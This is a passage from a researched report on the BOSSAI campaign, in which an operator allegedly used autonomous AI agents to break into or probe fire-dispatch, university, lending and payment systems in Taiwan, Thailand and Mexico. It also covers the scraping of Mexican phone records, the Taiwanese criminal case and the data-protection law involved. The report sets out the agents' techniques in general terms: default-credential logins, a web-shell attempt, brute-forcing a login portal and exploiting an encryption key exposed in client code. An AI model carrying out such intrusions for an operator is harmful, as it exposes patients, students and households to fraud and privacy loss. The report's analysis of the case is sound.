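*與防詐軟體Whoscall同集團 袋鼠金融遭駭* (謝, 2026) describes a separate Taiwanese case in which an attacker apparently accessed the names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses of some people who had applied for credit cards or loans through a financial website. Contact details like these are easy to find for many people, but these records also show that the person applied for credit, and through which site. As of 30 November, the company knew of no fraud or financial loss. It attributed the intrusion to automated AI methods, but there is no known connection with BOSSAI, and the site should not be assumed to be the unnamed lender.

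### The payment service's card check

The security code, often called the CVV, is the three- or four-digit number printed on a payment card. A shop may store a customer's card number, but the card networks' rules forbid it to keep the code once the bank has approved the payment. A thief who copies the shop's customer database should therefore get card numbers without codes. Websites ask for the code to check that the person entering it has seen the card, or at least has more than a leaked list of numbers. The check is far from perfect, because fraudsters also trick people into entering the code on fake websites.

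In a mobile-payment app, the code check matters most when a user links a card, because the user typically enters the card's details once and the app can then charge the card many times without asking for the code again. If the service accepts a wrong code at this stage, someone with another person's card number could link the card to his own account and spend that person's money.

Card numbers without security codes are plentiful. *737,793 Payment Cards Found on Server Linked to AI-Assisted Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) describes a separate campaign, which the security company SOCRadar uncovered in November, in which an attacker used AI agents against payment processors. Only 184,965 of the 737,793 card numbers, about one in four, came with security codes, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026). A working code check would hinder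 anyone trying to use the rest, though many of those cards had also expired.

Fraudsters already link stolen cards to mobile wallets on a large scale. CyberMaterial's *chinese gang hits 115m us payment cards* (2025) describes criminal groups that used deceptive text messages to get people's card details, then set up mobile wallets with them. The article gives a hard-to-verify estimate of 115 million compromised American cards over about 15 months. Those groups got what they needed from the cardholders, so they didn't need a payment service with a broken check.

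The amount of fraud the BOSSAI flaw could have allowed depends on what happened after the service accepted a card. The bank that issued the card has the correct code, and a payment service normally has to check the code with the bank. The service may have skipped this check or ignored the result. It may also have accepted the card provisionally and left the bank to refuse the first payment, which would make the flaw much less serious. Many banks also send a one-time password to the cardholder's phone before they let an app use the card. The accounts don't describe any of these later steps.

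They also don't explain how anyone established the flaw. Testing whether the service accepts a wrong code requires entering a card, and none of the accounts identifies whose card it was. The operator may have used his own. If he used a stolen one, the test itself misused somebody's card, even if he never bought anything with it. The agents may instead have been working on a test version of the service, which developers often set up to accept invented card details. BOSSAI's agents also sometimes mistook failed tests for successes, so the finding's reliability depends on how well the researchers checked it. Reyes does not include it in his list of findings.

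No account of the campaign reports fraud through the payment service or card numbers among the victims' data on the operator's server. In the SOCRadar case, by contrast, the attacker's server held stolen card data in a layout that sellers of stolen cards use. If the BOSSAI operator had been collecting cards in bulk, the researchers would probably have found similar data. Small-scale fraud would be much harder to detect, because when a cardholder reports a strange charge, the bank may refund the money without finding out how the card came to be linked to an app.

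The payment service's country is also unconfirmed. It is probably Taiwan, because Lagonsin mentions the service in a passage about Taiwan, directly after the Taiwanese lender. But he doesn't say so, and the operator had targets in ten other countries.

### Banks and other lenders

The public accounts don't name the other banks and lenders on the operator's list, or give their number. Lagonsin includes financial groups among the campaign's main targets in Taiwan, so at least some were probably Taiwanese. The agents may have attacked a few of them and never contacted others. The attacked organisations that haven't been publicly described could include banks.

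Acronis's researchers probably saw no access to any bank, though they could see only the operator's side. A bank would have been one of the campaign's most newsworthy victims, and a security company has every reason to mention one. An omission is still possible, because the company's summary of confirmed breaches leaves out the lender.

A bank might not have noticed any scans by BOSSAI's agents among the many other attacks it faced. Taiwan Cooperative Bank reported that attempts to break into its systems had nearly doubled in the first ten months of 2026, according to bangkokbiznews' *แบงก์ไต้หวันถูกโจมตีไซเบอร์หนัก 'AI' ช่วยแฮกเกอร์เจาะระบบง่ายขึ้น* (2026), which links the growing attacks on Taiwanese banks to hackers' use of AI to find weaknesses. The increase can't be attributed to BOSSAI, because nobody has published how many requests its agents sent to banks, if they sent any.

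A much more damaging attack on a Taiwanese bank became public at about the same time as the BOSSAI research, so the two are easy to confuse, but there is no known link between them. In early November a thief moved more than NT$41.76 million (about US$1.3 million) out of the accounts of 418 Bank SinoPac customers, an average of almost NT$100,000 each. All of it went to the account of one man in his seventies, whom investigators provisionally ruled out as a suspect, according to 三立新聞網's *永豐銀盜轉全進他帳戶！7旬翁急喊冤：不知情 疑駭客「炫技」目的曝光* (2026). They suspected that an outside hacker had used a flaw in a supplier's product for the bank's new online-banking system. No report on BOSSAI describes money being taken from customers' accounts.

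### The regulator

The SinoPac theft prompted Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission, which regulates the country's banks, to call in security chiefs and other representatives from 76 financial institutions. 三立新聞網's *永豐銀遭駭案！金管會急召76家資安長 重塑防護網* (2026) reports that the commission told them to expose fewer systems to the internet, control their most powerful accounts, repair the riskiest flaws first and get their boards to commit more resources. It also urged them to use AI in their defences. As of early December 2026, the commission, the two companies and industry bodies do not appear to have responded publicly to the BOSSAI findings. The companies' silence is unsurprising, since a statement would identify them.

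Some of the commission's measures could have helped the lender anyway. Taking old pages off the internet removes any injection points in them, though that would not have been enough if the flaws were in the main application form. It is also unclear whether the commission supervises this lender, because a lending firm need not be a bank and none of the accounts identifies what kind of licence it had.

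Even for banks, the official figures depend partly on each bank's judgement. About 1 December, the commission published figures on a series of online-banking thefts. Nine banks had reported 13 affected customers and losses of nearly NT$2 million. 三立新聞網's *13人中招近200萬！網銀盜轉再添樂天商銀 金管會：不改標準但盯漏報* (2026) reports that these figures differed from those of the criminal police. The commission explained that it sets no loss threshold for reporting an incident. Each bank weighs the circumstances, and the commission can hold it to account later if it should have reported. Banks might therefore never report a few small frauds through a faulty card check to the regulator as a security incident.

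## Government systems in Taiwan

The operator targeted Taiwan far more heavily than any other country, according to The Hacker News. Apart from the Taipei systems, where the agents copied dispatch records and found patient files open, the article lists five targets tied to Taiwan's emergency services, one of which is a group of fire departments in five cities. Acronis's research confirms access to only one of these five targets, which belonged to a private company. The published findings therefore don't show the agents entering any government system in Taiwan outside Taipei. Taiwanese investigators disagree, saying that hackers using BOSSAI got into systems at the national fire agency and in the city of Taoyuan.

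### The fire-dispatch supplier

The private company sells technology for dispatching fire crews. The agents found the page for administering its database and used the default credentials to log in as "root", the account with full control. They could then open at least 18 tables.

A root account can normally change or delete records as well as read them. If the database fed a live dispatch system, a changed address could have sent a crew to the wrong street. No report describes such a change or explains what the database was for. It may have held customers' emergency records, invoices, or invented data for product demonstrations. Its 18 tables don't show which, because even a modest application can have that many.

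The agents next tried to install a web shell through a publicly known flaw, but failed. A web shell would have let the operator run commands on the server, which control of a database doesn't usually allow, and look for connections to the company's customers. The attempt may have failed because the company had already fixed the flaw. A company can easily update its software and still forget to change a default password. Or the server may never have had the flaw.

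The company belongs among the government targets because a firm that maintains dispatch software for several fire departments may store some of their records, or the passwords its engineers use to connect to their systems. A department can secure all its own machines and still lose data through such a firm. The published accounts don't identify the company's customers, but if its tables did hold records from several departments, that one login did more damage than all the scans of city fire departments.

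A Taiwanese case with no known link to BOSSAI shows how a contractor can put an agency's data at risk. On 4 November, the day Acronis published its research, Taiwan's Bureau of Consular Affairs discovered a suspected break-in at its website. 報新聞's *領務局遭駭因委外更新設定錯* (2026) reports that the digital minister blamed a configuration error a contractor made during an update. The error created a new weakness, which hackers found with an AI scanning tool. A legislator put the losses at 72,700 photo files, 26,072 scanned authorisation documents from Taiwan's New York office and nearly 800 applications for a business travel card. The head of the government's cyber security agency said the bureau should have checked the contractor's work, using outside consultants if it lacked the skills, but he wasn't sure whether it had done so.

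The supplier also left an administration page exposed to outsiders, and some government bodies had made a similar mistake. In June the cyber security agency warned that anyone on the internet could open the management pages of some agencies' network equipment because those agencies hadn't limited which addresses could connect, according to 三立新聞網's *政府機關網通設備外露 資安署示警* (2026). Such a limit would probably have kept BOSSAI's agents from reaching the supplier's panel, even with the default password in place.

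### Four targets without confirmed access

The agents came closest at an emergency management information system, where they found a real design error. When a user logs in, a website typically gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user on each later page. This system encrypted its cookies with AES-256, a strong standard method. But the developers had put the key in the code that the site sends to visitors' browsers, so the encryption protected very little.

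The key let the agents read the contents of a session cookie, including an administrator's identity. Acronis reports no confirmed compromise, and knowing an administrator's identity is not the same as being logged in as that person. Whether the key could have led to a login depends on how the server checks its cookies, which the press accounts don't describe. A cookie normally stays between its owner's browser and the site, and the accounts don't explain how the agents got one containing an administrator's identity. The system may have given that information to any visitor. If the agents instead took the cookie from an administrator's session, they were closer to a break-in than "no confirmed compromise" suggests.

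At the national disaster-response centre, the operator's scanner wrongly reported a critical flaw in Apache, a widely used web server program. Scanners often make this mistake when they rely on the version number a server reports, because an administrator can install a security fix without changing that number. Acronis's findings, as The Hacker News relays them, don't include the cause of this error or anything else about the centre, so there is no reason to count it as a victim.

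The agents tried to guess logins for the national fire agency's portal by brute force, submitting one combination after another. The portal is a valuable target because it uses single sign-on, which lets staff open several systems with one login. One correct guess could therefore open more than one of them. No account includes the number of attempts or what stopped them. The usual defences are limits on repeated attempts and a second login step, and either could have stopped the agents.

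In the five cities, the agents only scanned fire department systems to identify the systems' software. Attackers do this to look up known flaws, so the scans were preparation for attacks that may never have followed. The accounts do not name the five cities, so it is unclear whether Taoyuan was one of them.

### Other government portals

Lagonsin lists "government portals" among the campaign's main targets in Taiwan. He may mean the fire agency's login portal and similar pages, or portals outside the emergency services. The press coverage doesn't describe an attack on any portal outside the emergency services or give a number for them. The evidence shows, at most, that the operator was interested in them.

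The July attack on Taiwanese agencies by AI agents was separate from the BOSSAI campaign, so it can't fill this gap. Liu reports in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* that the agents mapped 21 government systems in four days, cracked 85 government user accounts and extracted 2,500 personnel records. BOSSAI isn't known to have done anything close to that inside government networks.

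The Taiwanese government had limited means to look for such weaknesses itself. The digital minister told legislators on 18 November that the cyber security agency had fewer than 200 staff and had to rely on private firms and on other ministries' security teams. His ministry planned to start using AI in December to check important systems. These checks could find a key left in a page's code, but they would help less with a supplier's database unless the government also checked its suppliers.

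### The conflict over the fire agency

Acronis found no confirmed access at the fire agency's portal. The Taoyuan police and prosecutors allege that suspects entered rescue information systems at the agency and at Taoyuan's fire department. According to 報新聞, the suspects obtained the time, place and type of emergency calls as they came in. *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊* (詹, 2026), from Taiwan's public broadcaster, and *總是快一步！無照殯葬勾駭客集團* (羅, 2026) give much the same account. These articles all relay one investigation, so their agreement adds little evidence.

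The two accounts may concern different systems. Acronis's finding is about a staff login page, whereas the Investigation Bureau, which worked on the case with the police, refers to dispatch systems, as 張 reports. The accounts also differ on location. Acronis confirmed the theft of dispatch records from Taipei, and none of the English-language accounts of its research names Taoyuan as a target. The Taiwanese articles name Taoyuan and the national agency but don't mention Taipei. The researchers and the investigators each seem to have seen part of a larger set of attacks.

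A single sign-on portal leads to other systems, which weakens this explanation. The agents might have guessed a password correctly and gone from the portal straight into the agency's dispatch system. If so, the researchers should have found a successful login, provided the server they examined held a record of it.

The server may not have held a record of an earlier break-in at the fire agency. The investigators date the attacks from April, while Acronis wrote on 4 November that it had identified the campaign "in recent weeks" and watched it for only 12 days. On 2 September, probably before the researchers started watching, the police caught the funeral operator accused of working with the hackers. If the agents had entered the fire agency's systems for his benefit, there may have been little reason for them to go back by October. The server also held older files, including dispatch records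 from Taipei, so its operator had not removed everything of that kind. But the investigators say the suspects worked through rented servers abroad, and the record of an earlier break-in could be on one of those.

A third possibility is that the hackers obtained the data through a connected system rather than the portal. Dispatch software has to exchange data with other systems, and a poorly protected connection can give an outsider the same records that staff see after logging in. BOSSAI's agents had obtained dispatch data in Taipei in a similar way, by pulling the records from an API. Taoyuan's fire department responded to the case by changing the security of its system connections. That may mean the hackers got in through one of them, but the department could have made the change as a precaution without knowing how they got in.

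The explanation with the most support is that the accounts describe different systems, because the descriptions themselves differ. A connected system is the most likely route in Taoyuan, but the only evidence for it is one line in a press statement. The difference in dates could explain why Acronis saw no trace of a break-in, but it doesn't show that one took place. All three explanations could be true.

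The investigators could also be wrong, or claiming more than their evidence shows. They say the suspects bought radios programmed to the fire service's channels and listened to dispatch calls. Some of the information that reached the funeral trade may have come from those radios, so it doesn't prove that anyone entered a computer system. The records of abnormal connections are better evidence of a break-in. They come from the affected systems, which Acronis could not examine, and should count for more than the absence of a trace on the attacker's server. Still, an abnormal connection doesn't by itself show what the intruder read, and the investigators have not published the records.

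Proof of a break-in at the fire agency would not show how much BOSSAI's agents contributed. The Investigation Bureau says the agents carried out the attacks on the dispatch systems. Radar Digital points out that neither Acronis's research nor the official statement ties the three suspects to every episode in the campaign. The fire agency could resolve much of the conflict by naming the system and the dates, but 張, 詹 and 報新聞 quote no statement from it.

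### Taoyuan's response

Taoyuan's fire department has said more about its defences than any other public body in the case. It told reporters on 16 November that it had adjusted the security of its system connections after receiving intelligence. It did not say who supplied the intelligence, when it arrived or exactly what the department had changed. It also did not explicitly say that anyone had entered its systems.

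According to 張, the department also said that it would:

- keep watching for abnormal logins and other irregular log entries
- install endpoint detection and response, which is software that looks for suspicious behaviour on individual computers and servers
- block malicious internet addresses
- run regular penetration tests

Blocking addresses is probably the weakest of these measures against an attacker like the BOSSAI operator, who had many rented servers and could get a new address by renting another. Monitoring the logs should be more useful, since unusual connections led the investigators to the suspects, but someone has to notice them quickly. By the investigators' dates, the attacks began about five months before the police caught the funeral operator, whose arrest resulted from a dispute with a bereaved family.

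詹 also reports that the department will regularly change its encryption settings to keep hackers from stealing the content of its communications. The statement is too short to tell whether this refers to the radio network or to data passing between systems. If it refers to the radio network, the measure addresses the alleged eavesdropping, which work on the department's computers could not prevent. Otherwise, it belongs with the change to the connections.

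### Thailand and Mexico

All of BOSSAI's known access to emergency systems was in Taiwan, and the disclosed cases include no break-in at a government department or agency in Mexico or Thailand, the other two countries where it had victims. Some summaries of the campaign can give the impression that it broke into government systems in all three. The Hacker News, for example, accurately lists emergency services and military systems among the targets and reports that the agents collected data or accessed systems at about ten organisations across the three countries.

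The known victims in Thailand are universities. Some may be public, as many Thai universities are, but a state university's website is very different from a ministry's network. The Mexican phone records came partly from government data, but no account describes a break-in to obtain them. An agent found the Honduran military system during a search about Mexico and did not pursue it.

A government breach in Mexico or Thailand remains possible, because press accounts identify only about seven of the roughly ten organisations the agents reached. But if Acronis had found one, the press would probably have mentioned it, since the same accounts mention a Honduran system that nobody attacked.

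## Household phone records in Mexico

BOSSAI's largest known collection of personal data is household phone records from Mexico. The operator compiled about 206,800 records into his own directory and separately scraped about 124,000 from a directory site. Unlike the data from the Thai universities and the Taiwanese lender, these records aren't known to have come from a break-in.

Each record in the compiled directory held a phone number, name, address and postal code, according to Lagonsin. The directory covered several cities and affluent neighbourhoods, which the press accounts don't name. The accounts also don't describe what the scraped records contained, though a listing on such a site would normally include at least a name and number.

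Together the two sets hold at most 330,800 different records. Lagonsin calls the scraped records "additional", which could mean that they covered other households or only that the operator collected them in a second effort. If every scraped record also appeared in the compiled directory, the total would be 206,800. The number of people affected is harder to estimate, because several people may share a home phone and old listings may describe people who have moved or died. Even the highest figure is under 1% of the about 35 million occupied homes counted in Mexico's 2020 census.

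### Where the names came from

Reyes reports that the compiled directory drew on government statistics, postal code lists and telecom authority data. The statistics could have shown which areas are wealthy. The postal code lists could have filled gaps in incomplete addresses, since such lists link each neighbourhood to its code, city and state. Telecom authorities commonly publish tables showing the town and phone company for each block of phone numbers, which could have helped someone locate a number or recognise one that can't exist.

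These sources don't normally name the people who live at an address. Statistical offices publish totals for an area, a postal code covers many homes, and tables of number blocks list phone companies rather than their customers. The published accounts don't identify the source of the names.

A phone directory seems the most likely source of the names. Acronis lists phone directories among the operator's targets, and he is known to have scraped one. But even if all 124,000 scraped records went into the compiled directory, at least 82,800 of its records would have needed another source.

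The names could also have come from an older leak. *Live Science*'s "Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government" describes a separate campaign in which a small group used commercial AI models to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The stolen data included 15.5 million vehicle registration records, with names and addresses. Nothing connects that data to the BOSSAI operator, but if he did use a leaked file, part of his directory would be data stolen by someone else.

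Some of the records may not describe real households. A language model asked to build a directory could produce convincing entries by combining common surnames with real streets and phone numbers in valid ranges. BOSSAI's agents invented weaknesses in websites, though no account reports that they invented people. Comparing a sample of the records with known households would show whether the records are real, but the press accounts don't mention anyone doing this.

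### Whether the agents entered a Mexican system

No published account describes a break-in at a Mexican organisation. The Hacker News lists Mexico among the countries with victims, but the scraping of the directory site could explain that.

Lagonsin writes that activity in Mexico "centred more on" bulk collection of residential data, which does not rule out other activity. The agents apparently did some, because one of them came across the Honduran military system during a search related to Mexico. At least one search there was therefore turning up computer systems as well as phone listings. The agents may have scanned some Mexican organisations, but the search does not show that they broke into any.

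The accounts describe only scraping, with no mention of the software getting past a login or a block on automated visitors. If it had to do so, the case would be closer to unauthorised access than if it collected listings open to any visitor, which a person could have copied more slowly by hand.

### Does compiling public data do new harm?

One argument for dismissing the Mexican records is that they resemble a phone book. For decades, phone companies delivered printed books of names, addresses and numbers to people's homes, and most customers put up with it. On this view, the operator learned only what his sources had already made available, so a criminal could still look up the same facts there if the operator's copy were deleted.

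This argument is strongest for a single household, because someone who already knows a resident's name and city gains little from the operator's file if a public directory lists the same person. The argument holds only if the names came from a public source, which nobody has established.

The comparison with a printed phone book is much weaker for the collection as a whole. A phone book is arranged by surname, so it helps a reader who already has someone in mind. The operator's file covers affluent neighbourhoods and includes postal codes, so a criminal can pick a wealthy area and get a list of people to call without having heard of any of them.

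Suppose that one household in ten across a city has enough savings to interest a fraudster, compared with four in ten in a wealthy neighbourhood. By calling only that neighbourhood, he would need an average of two and a half calls to reach a suitable household, instead of ten. These figures are invented, and plenty of people in wealthy areas aren't rich, but the fraudster only needs better odds than he would get by calling random numbers.

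A fraud case from August 2026 shows how much effort criminals put into this kind of sorting. Ticong (2026), in *Crypto Scammer Uses Claude Code on 100K+ Numbers in Vishing*, describes a scammer who used an AI coding tool on more than 100,000 phone numbers to find and deceive cryptocurrency owners. The security company Rapid7, which uncovered the operation, found about 885,000 numbers on the scammer's server. The scammer used software to check numbers for signs that their owners held cryptocurrency, such as an account with a particular exchange, and moved the likely ones to the next stage of the fraud. An exchange account is a much better sign that someone has money to steal than a postcode in a wealthy area. But the BOSSAI directory also had home addresses, which are useful for other crimes.

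Burglars could use these records to pick out homes in wealthy areas, then call to check whether anyone is likely to be there. The records could also help with telephone extortion, a common crime in Mexico, in which a caller may claim to have kidnapped a relative or to be watching the house. The threat is more frightening if the caller knows the victim's name and street.

The harm grows when criminals combine the directory with other data. 蕃新聞's *加拿大企業連環爆個資外洩* (2026), which summarises Canadian reporting on leaks in Canada, cites Ali Dehghantanha, a computer scientist at the University of Guelph. He says companies tend to look at each leak on its own, while fraud groups combine the fragments. Criminals can use AI tools with leaked addresses, phone numbers and billing records to produce convincing phishing messages or calls in a cloned voice. Phone numbers make records easy to match because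 the same number can appear in a directory, a shop's customer list and a bank's records.

In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, a 1989 case about criminal records, the US Supreme Court held that people keep a privacy interest in a file that gathers facts otherwise scattered among courthouses and police stations. The difficulty of finding those facts had protected people in practice, and compiling them removed that protection. The ruling doesn't apply in Mexico, but its reasoning fits the BOSSAI directory well.

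This directory is a fairly clear example of how compiling public data can do new harm, but the press accounts don't report that the operator sold the records, called anyone on the list or passed the list to burglars.

### Who the victim is

The residents have the most to lose, because they face a higher risk of fraud if the records are real. Most of them have probably never heard of BOSSAI, and they can do little about the exposure, since changing a phone number is inconvenient and moving house is impractical.

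The directory site has a weaker claim because it still has the listings the operator copied and presumably shows them to other visitors. It may have a commercial complaint, especially if it charges for access or forbids scraping. Residents could also have a complaint against the site if it published their details without asking them.

If the operator used only what the statistical office and the telecom authority had published, they lost nothing, and it would be wrong to call them victims of BOSSAI. They could still learn from the case, because someone who attaches names to detailed statistics about an area can use them to find its richest streets. But withholding such statistics would hurt the planners and researchers who need them, and an experienced criminal probably knows where the wealthy neighbourhoods are anyway.

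The agents are not confirmed to have entered any Mexican organisation's systems. Mexico might still rank first, ahead of Taiwan and Thailand, by the number of people whose details the operator held, but nobody has published enough figures for those countries to be sure.

After the break-ins at the nine government agencies, each agency could look for the way in, close it and work out whose records the intruders took. A directory compiled from open sources can't be fixed this way. Removing listings from the site would stop the next person from scraping them, but the operator would still have a copy.

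### Mexico's 2025 data-protection law

Mexico's Federal Law on the Protection of Personal Data Held by Private Parties took effect in March 2025 and replaced a 2010 law of the same name. It generally requires companies and private individuals to have a person's consent before using that person's data. One exception covers data in a "publicly accessible source".

The new law defines this term more narrowly than the old one. Under the 2010 law, it covered databases that anyone could consult, free or for a fee, and the law's regulations gave telephone directories as an example. The 2025 law covers databases, systems or files that the public may consult *by provision of law*, again free or for a fee. It also excludes sources whose information was obtained unlawfully.

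Read literally, the new definition makes it harder to defend scraping a private directory site, because a law must provide for public access to the listings even if anyone can already open the site. Without such a law, anyone who copies them can't rely on this exception and needs consent or another legal ground. An official register that the law opens to the public would more easily qualify. Names from a leaked file would fall outside the exception.

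Data-protection law covers information about people who can be identified. A postal code by itself identifies nobody, so the operator could freely use the lists of statistics, postal codes and number blocks until he attached them to a named household. The neighbourhood and postal code then became part of the named person's data.

Even when a source qualifies, the exception removes only the need for consent. The law still requires, among other things, that the use be lawful, serve a stated purpose and involve no more data than that purpose needs. A list of wealthy households compiled for fraud would fail these tests even if every line came from an official register.

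Enforcing the law against the operator would be difficult, since he was in Taiwan and the law is mainly designed for organisations that Mexican authorities can reach. The directory site may be easier to reach, if it operates in Mexico. When a security breach significantly affects people, the law also requires the organisation that held their data at the time to tell them. If the site published its listings openly and nobody broke in, it may have had no breach to report.

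### Reactions in Mexico

By early December 2026, neither the Mexican authorities nor the country's press appeared to have responded to the BOSSAI findings. The anti-corruption ministry, which took over enforcement of the data-protection law in 2025, had been investigating a larger case since September. A seller on the messaging app Telegram had offered almost 13 million personal records, about 39 times the highest possible total for BOSSAI. El Imparcial's *Casi 13 millones de datos personales de mexicanos aparecen a la venta* (2026) reports that the records were attributed to call centres and that the ministry was examining possible links to databases at 13 companies.

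Those records reportedly included names, home addresses, phone numbers and bank data, according to Prensa Libre's *México investiga presunta filtración de 12.9 millones de registros con datos personales* (2026). They would be more useful to a fraudster than the BOSSAI directory, and the ministry had companies it could question about their source. Public accounts of the BOSSAI case don't identify the directory site or the source of most of the names, so Mexican officials would first have to get that information from Acronis or investigators in Taiwan.

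## The criminal case in Taiwan and what victims were told

On 16 November 2026, twelve days after Acronis published its research, Taiwanese investigators announced a criminal case against three men they accuse of running a system named BOSSAI. They allege that from April 2026 the men used the system's agents to take emergency callout data from fire service systems, then sold it to funeral businesses. A court ordered two of the men detained. The third is free on bail of NT$137,000, about US$4,300.

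The data allegedly included callouts for cardiac arrests outside hospital. Most of these patients die, so an undertaker who learns the address at once can approach the family before they have called anyone else. 張 reports that the Investigation Bureau, part of Taiwan's justice ministry, alleges that the buyers did this. No court has ruled on these allegations, and Radar Digital notes that detention and bail are precautionary measures and do not amount to a conviction.

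### How a quarrel over a funeral led to the hackers

The case began on 2 September, when an undertaker in Taoyuan got into a heated argument with a bereaved family and the police came. They searched him, found a vaping cartridge containing an illegal drug and arrested him, according to 詹. The police allege that his funeral company was not legally registered, that he told families a government body had sent him to help, and that he then charged them high fees for services he didn't provide.

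The police and the Investigation Bureau formed a team under a Taoyuan prosecutor to trace how he had found out about the incidents. 報新聞 reports that the team compared the abnormal connection records with traces of internet use and other digital evidence. This led to the three men, who all have a background in information technology, according to the police. The team also identified the second-hand dealer who allegedly sold the undertaker his fire-service radios.

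Without the undertaker's argument, the police might have taken much longer to find the alleged hackers. The published accounts don't credit Acronis or an alarm in the fire systems with starting the investigation.

The accounts differ on the dates of the searches and the number of people involved:

| Account | Searches | Suspects mentioned | Held in detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 報新聞, from the police | 10 and 12 November | Three alleged hackers and the radio dealer, besides the undertaker | Two alleged hackers |
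| 張, from the Investigation Bureau | 12 and 13 November | Three alleged hackers, besides the funeral businesses | Not given |
| 詹, with a prosecutors' spokesperson | Not given | Three alleged hackers, the radio dealer and the undertaker | Two alleged hackers and the undertaker |
| Radar Digital, from the Investigation Bureau | 12 and 13 November | Three people under investigation | Two |

Most of these differences are easy to explain. The bureau counted only the alleged hackers. The police counted everyone they arrested in November, which includes the radio dealer but not the undertaker, whom they had caught in September. Each agency may also have listed only the searches its own officers joined, which would mean the searches spanned three days.

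The number of detentions is harder to reconcile. 報新聞 reports that the court refused to detain the radio dealer, so prosecutors had apparently asked to detain three of the four people arrested in November and succeeded with two. 詹 reports a third detention. It may be the undertaker's, perhaps from his earlier case, or it may come from confusing requests with approvals. The police account is probably more reliable for the November arrests because it gives each person's outcome.

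The police referred the case to prosecutors for suspected offences under the telecommunications law, the data-protection law and the criminal code's computer-misuse provisions. No indictment appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Taiwan's Code of Criminal Procedure allows two months of detention before an indictment, and a court can extend this once by another two. To keep the two detained men in custody, prosecutors must therefore indict them by about mid-January, or mid-March with an extension.

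### One operator or three suspects?

Acronis's researchers are highly confident that BOSSAI's operator is a single person in Hualien City, on Taiwan's east coast, according to The Hacker News, but the investigators accuse three men. The two groups may be describing different systems, in which case both could be right.

The name is the most obvious link, but it doesn't prove a connection on its own, because Acronis had made it public before the searches and the investigators could have borrowed it for whatever they found. However, 羅 reports that the alleged hackers used an online handle that begins with the same four letters as BOSSAI, which makes it more likely that the name came from the suspects themselves.

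The location also matches. The bureau searched eight places in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan, including the homes of the three men and of other people connected to the case. Only about one in 75 of Taiwan's residents lives in Hualien County, so eight homes picked at random would have about a 10% chance of including at least one there, and three homes about a 4% chance. These figures are only a rough guide, because criminals and their associates aren't spread at random. The match would also be weaker evidence if Acronis's findings had led investigators to Hualien, though the investigators had been working on the case since September.

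Both accounts involve emergency dispatch data, but this is a weaker link because other criminals have wanted the same data. In September 2025, Taiwan's public broadcaster, for which 詹 reports, covered a Kaohsiung case in which hackers allegedly broke into the city's 119 system and worked with funeral businesses. The bureau also describes the use of several AI agents, which is a more distinctive similarity.

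Together, these links make it very likely that Acronis and the investigators are describing the same system, but they don't show that all three suspects operated it.

Acronis's finding of a lone operator could be consistent with there being three suspects if the men divided the work. Acronis based this finding on the operator's server, which shows who was giving the agents instructions. Someone who found buyers, paid for servers or collected the money might leave no trace there, but prosecutors could still charge him as an accomplice. Acronis also says it is unclear whether the operator had "any specific affiliation", so its finding doesn't rule out partners.

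Police described all three men as technically trained, which fits this explanation less well, but there was other technical work to do. An undertaker who wants to reach a family before competitors needs new callouts within minutes, so a single copy of old dispatch records would not have supported the alleged business for long. One man could have run BOSSAI while another maintained a feed of new callouts on a different server, but this is only a guess, since no source describes such an arrangement.

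The group could also have shrunk before Acronis began watching. Two of the men might have stopped after the police caught the undertaker in September, leaving one to carry on with other targets.

One side may be wrong. Three people sharing an account can look like one person, although differences in their writing and working hours would often reveal them. Investigators also sometimes accuse someone whose part turns out to be small or innocent. A division of labour seems the most plausible explanation, mainly because it doesn't require either side to be wrong. An indictment should help settle the question, since prosecutors would have to describe what each man allegedly did.

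### The victims outside the criminal case

The published case concerns rescue data and does not tie any suspect to the Thai universities, the Taiwanese lender or the Mexican phone records. If the investigators have correctly identified the man who ran BOSSAI, he is presumably responsible for those incidents too, but they have not publicly accused him of that. The other two men may not have been involved in those incidents.

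Prosecutors may find it harder to add the lender's case than another attack on a government system. Taiwan's criminal code generally requires a complaint from the victim before they can prosecute someone for breaking into a private company's computer, but it doesn't require one for attacks on government computers. Prosecutors can also bring some data-protection charges without a complaint, including for misusing personal data for illegal profit. For charges that do require a complaint, it matters whether anyone told the lender about the theft, because it can't file one if it doesn't know.

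### Who has been warned

The Hacker News notes that Acronis's report does not mention whether the researchers told the affected organisations or Taiwan's authorities. They may still have done so, since security researchers commonly warn victims before publishing, often through a national response team, and don't always write about it.

Taoyuan's fire department is the only public body in the case known to have received a warning. The intelligence that prompted its security changes could have come from Acronis, but it is at least as likely to have come from the investigators, because they were already examining connections to the department's systems.

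The only warnings in Thailand that Spring News reports are the National Cyber Security Agency's Facebook post and ThaiCERT's general advice. Neither names any institutions, so a university couldn't learn from them that it is one of the three that lost data. Someone with access to Acronis's evidence would have to tell the university privately, and no public source reports whether anyone has.

Taoyuan's civil affairs bureau has also given the public advice about undertakers. It told 詹 that a legitimate undertaker won't ask a family to apply for funeral facilities as if they were arranging the funeral themselves. Families can also look up licensed firms on an official website. This is useful to anyone who loses a relative in future, but it doesn't help families find out whether someone sold the details of their emergency call.

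### Whether the data is still exposed

The Hacker News also notes that Acronis's report is unclear about whether outsiders can still reach the exposed data. For the Taipei patient platform, that depends on whether the fire department has put the records behind a login, and for the universities and the lender, on whether developers have repaired the vulnerable pages. None of these organisations has publicly confirmed a repair.

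Repairs would not remove the copies of victims' data that the agents made. 報新聞 lists phones, computers, tablets, communications equipment and notebooks among the seized items, but not the rented servers abroad. Copies could still be on those servers, and other people may have them too. If the researchers found the operator's server open on the internet, someone else could have found it as well, but the published accounts don't explain how the researchers got in.

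### When Thai law requires notification

Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act covers universities. An organisation that learns of a personal data breach must report it to the data-protection regulator without delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours. It does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected and explain what it is doing to help them.

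The regulator's 2022 rules allow a late report if the organisation has a good reason, but only up to 15 days after it learned of the breach. An organisation that fails to report can be fined up to three million baht, roughly US$90,000.

The three universities that lost data would probably have to report to the regulator. They may also have to tell students, depending on what the agents copied. National identity numbers would probably count as a high risk, but names and faculties alone might not. Whether the universities must tell the staff listed in the administrator table depends largely on whether the table held usable passwords. The two universities with injection points but no confirmed theft would first have to investigate, because a vulnerable page is not in itself a breach of personal data.

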